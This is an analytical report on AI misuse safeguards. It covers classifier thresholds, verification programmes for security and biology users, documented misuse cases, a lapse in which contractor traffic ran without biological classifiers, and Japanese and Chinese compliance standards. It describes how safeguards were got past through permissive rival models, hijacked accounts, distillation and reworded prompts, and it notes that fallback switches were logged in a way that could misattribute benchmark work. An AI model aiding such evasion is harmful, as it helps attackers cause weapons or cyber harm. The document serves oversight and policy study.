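Suppose that answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. The developer should then block any request with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, or about 0.1%. Even a classifier that works correctly would therefore block a request that is 99.8% likely to be innocent. The threshold depends heavily on the developer's guess about how much harm an answer could do, which nobody can measure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

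The easiest way to let more requests through is to raise the threshold for blocking, but this also lets more harmful ones through. *A Biosecurity Agent (2025)*, which proposes safeguards for biology assistants, found the same trade-off in its tests. The strictest setting resisted jailbreaks better than a more moderate one but wrongly flagged more harmless requests.

Rewriting the rules can avoid some of this trade-off. A crude classifier might give a question about cholesterol and a question about modifying a virus the same 0.2% chance of being harmful, and so block both. A better one might give the cholesterol question a 0.001% chance and the virus question 0.5%, so the developer can answer the cholesterol question without accepting any more risk. Anthropic presents its August revision as this kind of improvement, and its examples are plausible, though a higher threshold could also have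 contributed to the drop in fallbacks.

Fallback also changes the calculation, because a blocked user still gets an answer. If an answer from Opus is worth 80% as much to a user as one from Fable, a wrong block does a fifth as much harm as an outright refusal. In the example above, this lowers the threshold from about 0.1% to 0.02%, which gives the developer a reason to block more.

Anthropic has also loosened its cybersecurity safeguards. Since September, Fable 5.1 has been able to look for software vulnerabilities, although it still can't write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session. It also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which slightly overstates the gain in accuracy because part of the drop came from allowing work that the company had previously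 blocked on purpose. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) still goes to an Opus model.

### What blocked users lose

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers at the launch of Fable 5, when they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. The timing was awkward because Anthropic was promoting the new model's usefulness for drug discovery in the same announcement. Anthropic's own protein designers had used Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to speed up parts of their work about tenfold.

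*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's apps automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, a feature called fallback, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. Professional evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. Fable 5.2 API customers still have to configure it themselves, so a company that forgets may give its own customers a worse product than Anthropic's app.

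Because Anthropic sells the same model under different safeguards, its test scores give a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A five-point gap is noticeable but wouldn't ruin the product for an ordinary programmer. The gap could be much larger for someone who works entirely on blocked subjects, as the BioSecBench-Refusal results suggest for biologists.

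All these figures count interruptions or failed test questions, and most come from the developer. They can't show whether a blocked toxicologist lost thirty seconds or abandoned an experiment. A survey of what biologists, doctors and security teams did after being blocked would be more useful than another reported percentage reduction.

### How a security team gets verified

The calculation above treats every user alike, but the same question about a virus is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account. Suppose 1 in 500 anonymous people who ask it are malicious, compared with 1 in 50,000 people at vetted laboratories. Under the 0.1% threshold, the system should block the question from anonymous users and answer it for the laboratories. Verified access is meant to sort users into these groups.

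Anthropic started doing this on a small scale in May 2025, when it let some users past its classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation was legitimate, that they followed Anthropic's policies, and that they kept their systems secure. Its Cyber Verification Program later turned this into a regular application process with one level of access. One approval, confirmed in a September email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work for a single account.

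Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
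| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a firm of five penetration testers applies for Red Team Access. An administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number and verifies their own identity, which can involve a passport and a live selfie. The firm then has to show that its work is real. A recognised testing accreditation would be enough. Without one, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a recent document, such as a client reference or a test report with the confidential parts removed.

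Next, the firm declares that it has security controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices, and phishing-resistant logins. These controls matter because an account with looser limits on what the model will answer is worth more to a thief. At this stage, Anthropic has only the firm's word that the controls exist, which is weaker evidence than a certificate it can look up.

If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for the rest of the review. Even full approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so a company that tests other people's systems has to apply again to serve clients. Those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and they can't send requests to the model or read its raw answers.

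After approval, most business customers still need an administrator to assign the new access to a particular workspace and choose who may use it. In the developer console, if the firm goes over its limit of 75 people, every workspace loses the access until the number comes down.

The testers can then ask for exploits and attack tools that the public models would block. They still can't get help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or physical damage, or with any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic warns that the classifiers will still block some work they are supposed to allow.

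The programme normally requires participants to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models, the standard period was 30 days from launch, with a log of every time a person looked at the data. Some organisations have an exemption, and Anthropic is building a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account instead. Automated checks would still run there, but by default the customer would do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but the user's own employer would be the first to look at a suspicious conversation.

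Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Selling a service to clients without the separate approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets the company warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts if it suspects a violation. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

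### Biologists, and OpenAI's version

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, works on the same principle but opened more slowly. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled, while other researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models. A verified biologist gets safeguards designed for professional research, but all the other safeguards, including those against hacking, stay on. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company was working with the government to add partners abroad.

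Anthropic's caution makes more sense for biology than for software, because a company can patch a program after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread.

OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it and also applied to Anthropic's cyber programme, calls the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, lists a TechCrunch headline from 30 April about OpenAI restricting its Cyber model after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Anthropic's tiers mostly depend on what a user has proved in advance, whereas OpenAI's high-risk flags, which make GPT-6 Astra stricter, can respond to something the user has done.

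Besides verifying users, developers can give people the benefit of a restricted model by building it into a product with a narrow purpose. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer a model they can talk to. Someone who receives only a patch gets much less that they could use in an attack. The drawback is that customers can't ask about anything the product wasn't built to do.

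### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, which still falls back to weaker Opus models on flagged questions. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is for verified users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores, along with those for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that verified users can also get with reduced safeguards.

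| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| Cybersecurity scenarios | Not given | 76.3% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| Finding known software flaws again | Not given | 89.6% | 81.3% without safeguards |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

The two versions score almost the same on general research tasks, so a physicist gains little from being verified. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score. That is a sensible way to report what the model can do, but a drug company that reads "85.1%" on the Fable 5.2 page and buys Fable 5.2 won't get that performance unless it is accepted into the life sciences programme.

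The protein scores also suggest that verification matters more than having the newest model. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 came within 2.5 points of Mythos 5.2. A verified laboratory using Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, would lose much less than an unverified one whose questions went to Opus 5 with its safeguards on. In cybersecurity, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 was wider, at 8 or 9 points.

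### Is broad blocking worth the cost?

People who favour broad blocking start from the size of the possible harm. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help in biology that was unavailable elsewhere. It also cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological capability keeps rising from one generation of models to the next, even when its tests count refusals as failures. Supporters of broad blocking argue that if one missed request could contribute to a pandemic, blocking many legitimate biologists is justified. The realistic alternative to broad blocking in June was probably no Fable 5 at all, which wouldn't have helped those biologists either.

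Critics can accept the calculation and still dispute its inputs. Blocking a vaccine researcher might delay a treatment, so false positives can sometimes lead to deaths too. Blocking also prevents less harm than it appears to if the attacker uses another model, so *H* should include only the additional harm that access to this model would enable. In cybersecurity, open-weight models may catch up within months, while blocking hinders legitimate users without verified access the whole time.

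I find the case for blocking stronger in biology. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offered help nobody could find elsewhere, blocking kept that help from determined attackers, at least at first. That argument gets weaker as other models catch up, and it relies on the company's own tests. It also justifies blocking questions about blood tests for two months only as a tradeoff for an early release.

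Critics say that strict safeguards slow down cybersecurity defenders who are already behind. They have a point, but access to a better model may help defenders less than critics expect. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports that experts see repairing flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) has admitted that its partners in Project Glasswing, its first access scheme for Mythos, found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Safeguards can still slow repairs, however, because a team has to confirm that a flaw is real before fixing it, and validating exploits is one of the tasks for which Anthropic tells people to seek verification.

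### Who can pass the checks

Verification also gives some security firms an advantage over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on their people, data and equipment, but now they also need approval from a supplier that may sell its own security products.

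Anthropic's evidence requirements favour established organisations. A large company applying for its in-house red team can submit an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid researchers for at least a year. A separate route makes it easier for small testing firms to qualify, but a firm that opened six months ago can't use it. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Specialized Access involves a review with the US government, which may be uncomfortable for a power company outside the US, even if it is eligible.

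Some of the defenders who most need help are the least able to qualify. Anthropic says people who protect critical infrastructure and open-source software are severely short of resources. Defense Access is fairly easy to get, with no seat limit by default and a two-day target, but its security requirements rise on 15 December 2026. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings may not have time to meet them.

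Anthropic has responded by offering free scans to open-source projects and $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them. Both are useful, and a volunteer may prefer a finished patch to another tool to learn. But the company still chooses which projects get the credits and what the scanner looks for. A fairer programme would let a trusted third party, such as a university or an open-source foundation, vouch for people who lack the usual paperwork. It would also publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects, broken down by country and size of organisation, so outsiders could check whether the objection is right.

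## Reports of misuse and of safeguards that failed

Red-team tests and human trials can only imitate misuse, but developers can also see actual misuse in their logs, which record what people ask and what the model does for them. In September 2026, Anthropic published its most detailed account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical.

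### Biological research with an unclear purpose

Five of the cases involve scientists whose work with Claude could have supported a biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Later edited some of the research papers | Blocked the first requests |
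| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Helped with planning, analysis and writing for weeks | Kept the work on two weaker models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Molecules from animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design tool | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

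The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. Research into changes that make it more dangerous is dual use. Anthropic investigated because the application described the researchers as civilians but listed a military institute as the site of the work.

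The requests had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. The classifier had worked as intended, but the research continued, with some editorial help from Claude and an unknown amount of help from the other models.

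Blocking had a clearer benefit in the bird flu case. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have stopped this work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic calls the help mainly clerical, although its description includes study design. It also estimates that a more capable model would have helped much more, which is plausible but not based on a comparison.

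Opus 5 drafted the entire poxvirus application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic notes that the same findings could help someone trying to strengthen it.

Anthropic's classifier mostly did not intervene in the venom and toxin cases, by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new molecules, largely with medical aims. The company concludes that no classifier can allow the benefits of such research and also prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer these abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. Identity checks would have confirmed that these users were working scientists, which Anthropic already accepts,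 and would have changed the outcome only if the company also rejected applicants because of their country or their institution's military ties.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve. A scientist doing the same work at an American university might have been allowed to use Claude, and would then be much less likely to appear in a report on misuse.

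Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already distrusted, so the results don't show how common such projects are among Claude's users in general.

### Cyberattacks carried out with weaker models

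Intent is clearer in the cyber cases. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for political campaigns. In most of the operations, Claude carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

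All these attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and cites their stronger safeguards as a reason. The safeguards probably helped, but attackers also had less access to these models, since Fable 5 had been public for less than three of the nine months and only selected organisations could use Mythos. The cases also show that attackers can do serious damage without the best model, so strict safeguards on the newest one leave much of the problem unsolved.

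Some of the attackers used access stolen from Anthropic's legitimate customers, and the activist's campaign relied on it for a month. Account checks do little to stop such attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a separate Anthropic document, the company has caught several attacks from hijacked accounts only by examining many requests together.

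Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The lone activist is good evidence for this, but some of the other cases are weaker evidence. Anthropic's evidence links the Russian-speaking group to an established espionage operation. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates, but one had already interned at a security company. Anthropic judges uplift from the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. It has no comparison group working without a model, as the human trials of uplift do, so it can't separate Claude's contribution from the attackers' own skill.

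Some evidence also suggests that such cases are unusual. The news site CoinGeek describes a Cambridge study of underground forums that found very little discussion of whether criminals' AI tools were useful. An earlier Anthropic report had described an extortion campaign against 17 organisations, but the study did not find that pattern across the wider underground. Skilled criminals may avoid discussing their methods on forums, so the study doesn't contradict Anthropic's cases, but it is a reason not to treat them as typical.

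The only misuse that Anthropic found on a Fable- or Mythos-class model was a case of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Since February 2026, the company has attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China, and it counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July. OpenAI has drawn attention to the practice since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of it in 2026. Distillation matters for dangerous information because the new model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. A classifier for harmful answers would find few in such a campaign.

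### Why nobody can count misuse from published cases

A well-documented case proves that something happened, and sometimes that a particular safeguard failed to stop it. It can't show how often such things happen, because the public sees only what remains after two stages of selection:

published cases = cases that occurred × share detected × share published

Suppose a developer publishes five cases of misuse. If it detects 90% of misuse and publishes half of what it detects, there were about 11 cases. If it detects 10% and publishes 10% of what it detects, there were 500. The number published can also double in a year because the developer got better at detecting misuse, even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

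Published cases show even less about what blocking prevented, because a user who gives up after a refusal leaves little for an investigator to report. The number of blocks doesn't measure the harm prevented either, since most blocked exchanges are harmless. To estimate that harm, a developer would have to know what its blocked users did afterwards, which it can't see when they move to another company's model, as the chikungunya platform arranged for its customers to do.

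Developers also have reasons to publicize some cases rather than others. WDBO, a broadcaster, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety concerns two days before the threat report appeared. Stories about dangerous users whom the company caught can make its models look powerful and its safeguards look effective. But developers also have reasons to withhold cases. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, describes the company as reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology. These pressures affect which cases the public hears about, but they don't make the published ones false.

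### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Terrorism cases often become public through police and courts, so the developer has less control over which details are released. In the best-known case, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven other people. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive material, including how much he could legally buy and where to find supplies along his route. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. An OpenAI investigator found the conversations only after the police had identified the soldier.

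In a statement reproduced in techyes' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion ChatGPT AI search*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had responded with information already on the public internet. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a police press conference, describes some of the answers as crucial to the plan. Both accounts can be true, since gun laws, shops and product details may all be public, but ChatGPT let the bomber gather them in about an hour. A refusal would have slowed him down, though it might not have stopped him.

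The connection between the questions and the attack is less clear in other cases. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), citing charges filed by India's National Investigation Agency, reports that one of the accused had asked about building explosive rockets. The bomb that killed 11 people was in a car, so his questions are evidence of what the group wanted but may have contributed little to the attack.

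Before a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025, the suspect asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting there, according to court records described in WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). A journalist or a frightened student might ask the same thing, so such questions would be hard for any system to refuse. As with the threatening traveller who asks when a railway station is busy, the warning was in the rest of the conversation. The suspect had also told ChatGPT that he saw no point in life, and it had tried to console him.

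Many of the other reports are still only allegations. An exception is the case of an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter who had discussed making and storing explosives with ChatGPT. A Vienna court gave him a two-year sentence, most of it conditional (VOL.AT's *Two Years Imprisonment for Vienna IS Supporter*). In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators accuse a man of researching bombs with ChatGPT for an attack in Paris. He denies planning an attack and says he was curious. At an English trial in September 2026, the defendant admitted possessing a device but denied that he meant to hurt anyone. The prosecutor argued that he accepted encouragement from ChatGPT while ignoring words of caution from people close to him (Columbia Gorge News). A classifier that looks for weapons information would not catch encouragement.

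Organised groups use chatbots too. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* covers a study based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist organisation in Nigeria. The interviewees said both of its main factions used chatbots for weapons support, planning and security, and named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three others. The interviews are better evidence of organised use than a single arrest, although former members may misremember or exaggerate, and interviews can't establish exactly what a chatbot answered.

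Anthropic's threat report describes a similar, better-documented case. A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. The company has since introduced classifiers aimed at high-yield explosives and weapons development.

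### What chatbots refuse, and what is available elsewhere

Police and prosecutors usually publish what a suspect asked and leave out what the chatbot refused. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) explains that security agencies often don't release the details. It also describes a test that provides some of this missing information. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models. It judged 32% of the answers usable, and 42% when it framed the same questions differently.

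The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring guns. The chemical result is the most worrying, because chemical weapons are among the subjects that developers say they guard most closely. These figures are averages over 27 models and may hide large differences between companies, but the best-known products have also failed. In November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

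Developers often reply that the information is available elsewhere, and several terrorism researchers partly agree. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may give an attacker more information faster but is unlikely to make an attack more successful. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. He worries more about people being able to converse with a chatbot, and contrasts having "a bomb-making coach" with finding a manual.

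Hadley's distinction fits the cases well. The Las Vegas attacker mostly wanted facts, which he could also have found with a search engine. The cell in Yemen wanted help working out why its rocket had failed, which it could not have found on any public website. The defence that information is public is therefore reasonable for simple facts but weak for troubleshooting.

### A warning that OpenAI did not pass on

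After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI set up an automated system that alerts its investigators when a user seems increasingly dangerous. In June 2025, the system flagged a Canadian user who had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided against it because it saw no imminent and credible plan. In February 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people in British Columbia, including children at a school. The province has said it will sue OpenAI for failing to report the conversations.

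The monitoring and the ban had both worked, but a ban only ends a person's access to a chatbot and can't prevent an attack that no longer requires one. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious about involving the police. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so if the system raised a serious alert about one user in a million each week, investigators would have 800 new people to consider. Most would probably be novelists, researchers or people venting their anger.

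Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants a law that requires chatbot companies to file reports, much as banks report suspicious payments. Sean Zadig, the security chief at Yahoo, objects that mandatory reporting could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, fears that the police would get too many reports to act on. A narrower law might meet some of these objections. It could cover only accounts that a company's investigators had reviewed and banned over violence. Such a law would have covered the Canadian user, though nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack.

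### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that one part of its traffic could not be flagged, a different failure from the Canadian case, which involved a decision about a flag. The company disclosed the failure on 14 August in its second Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose.

Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses the results in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended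 conversations with the models.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so two layers of safeguards failed together. If the log had kept working, somebody reading it could have noticed thousands of flags and no blocks.

Anthropic hadn't vetted these people itself. It admits that many of the outside companies couldn't have screened out even someone trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that such a person could probably have been hired by one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

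To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' red-team exercises | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all of the remaining 62 conversations and a random sample of 30 from the red-team exercises. They found a handful with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a novice would need help over weeks.

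The review is reassuring but limited. A malicious contractor could ask about weapons during red-teaming without attracting attention, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding no problems in a random sample of that size is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with problems in about 35 of the 378. Sonnet 5 checked only what people had written, so, like an input classifier, it could miss problems that appeared only in the models' answers. The short length of the conversations also offers limited reassurance, because the contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each and one person could have spread a long project over many conversations.

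Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The gap was open at the time, and the company hadn't considered its human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has now corrected the rating to low. The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from very low to low, because of unrelated recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

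The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's parameters or accessed customer data.

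These failures limit what the classifier tests can prove, because Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a system that was switched on, and their results don't apply to traffic that never passes through it. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but covers only 90% of traffic, it stops about 86% of them at best, and fewer if attackers look for the part it doesn't cover. A developer needs to test coverage separately, for instance by regularly sending a harmless request designed to be blocked through every route to the model and checking that each one is stopped.

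After this discovery, Anthropic considers it more likely that similar gaps exist that it doesn't know about. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right thing to worry about. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it is unclear whether other developers have had no such failures or haven't looked for them.

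## The documents that show compliance

A ministry that buys a chatbot can't read the developer's logs and can rarely afford an expert red team, so it has to judge the safeguards mostly from the supplier's own documents. Governments have begun to specify what these documents should contain. Japan asks for a description of the safeguards, China asks for test scores, and the newest rules for large developers call for a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

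### Japan's requirement 16

Japan revised its procurement guideline, DS-920, on 12 June 2026. The new version, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), took effect on 1 September. It binds officials, who pass its requirements on to suppliers through specifications and contracts. According to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026), each ministry's Chief AI Officer must report to an advisory board any project that is probably high-risk.

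The attached checklist has 33 requirements for suppliers. Twenty apply in principle to every purchase, seven apply only in certain cases, such as when the public will use the system, and six are optional but can earn a bidder points. Requirement 16, one of the twenty, is to limit harmful output such as information about terrorism and crime.

The wording about cyberattacks, terrorism and CBRN appears in a list of example measures under requirement 16. One example is a mechanism that leaves such information out of the output, or refuses to respond, when an evaluator enters test data containing it. Officials choose which examples to put in the specification, and bidders may propose other measures. So if the ministry's specification didn't mention CBRN, a supplier could meet requirement 16 without doing anything specific about it.

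As evidence, the checklist suggests a document explaining how the mechanism works. It sets no minimum number of test questions and no pass mark, so a supplier could submit a diagram of its filters and a paragraph about refusal training without running a test. The same requirement also gives a toxicity score as an example measure, and the suggested evidence for that includes the score and how the supplier measured it. But toxicity scores mainly measure aggressive language, so calm, polite weapon instructions could score well. Under requirement 17, on false information, a ministry can ask for the results of comparing the system's answers with another model's. The checklist could easily have suggested test results for the mechanism under requirement 16 too.

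Officials can also leave out requirement 16. DS-920 gives the example of a system that staff use only to search large numbers of internal documents. Leaving it out is sensible if the system can't do anything else, but a search tool built on a general chatbot may still answer questions unrelated to the documents. The ministry should check for this before dropping the requirement.

The form for judging whether a project is high-risk has a similar omission. It covers the consequences of a flawed answer, who will use the system, and whether an official will check each answer before anyone acts on it, but not how much the model could help an attacker, although a correct answer about a weapon is more dangerous than a flawed one. The guideline also contains little about AI agents, which mostly come under its general governance rules. Its one specific requirement is for systems that let users build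 their own agents. Officials must either restrict agents that act without anyone checking their output or have users report them before using them. That still leaves a significant gap for cybersecurity, because agents can carry out attacks themselves.

### How a test became a description

The example wording comes from section 3.1 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide, where it is phrased as a question about whether the system can leave the information out or reject the output. An evaluator can answer that question only by running the test. DS-920 turned the question into a feature that the system should have and suggested a description of that feature as evidence, so a test result was no longer needed.

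The guide was also written for a different purpose. Its main readers are managers at companies that develop or provide AI systems, who are also the main evaluators. When a manager asks her own engineers the question, she wants to find out whether the safeguard works, so an informal description may be enough. A bidder answering it for a ministry wants the contract, so the answer needs evidence that somebody else can check.

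A Japanese ministry's strongest means of getting evidence of compliance is probably its power to refuse to buy a system, because Japan has few other ways to demand it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains that the country promotes AI safety mainly through guidelines rather than binding rules. It also describes a voluntary questionnaire on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which 25 organisations had answered by March 2026.

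DS-920 encourages officials to look beyond the supplier's paperwork. Before release, they should check that the system meets the specification, using methods such as red-teaming and independent tests. After release, they should monitor its answers, for instance by sampling the logs. They should also consider contract terms that let the ministry obtain data and carry out an audit after an incident. Used carefully, these measures could make up for the weak evidence under requirement 16, but a busy official could still accept the diagram without further checks.

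### China's pass marks

China has set numerical thresholds in its standard for generative AI services. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

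According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, the current standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When an assessor samples 300 questions from each bank, the service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The number of failures allowed in each sample is:

0.05 × 300 = 15

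If the assessor used all 500 questions, the same threshold would allow 25 failures. A service can therefore answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse and still comply.

The second threshold is a clear improvement on the Japanese test item, because a service that refused everything would fail it. A service that barely passed both tests would refuse 95% of the questions it should refuse and 5% of the others, a difference of 90 percentage points. In the protein-design tests described earlier, the largest difference among 19 models was about 79 points. The Chinese thresholds are therefore demanding if the two banks contain closely matched questions, but easy to meet if one contains openly criminal requests and the other contains questions about geography.

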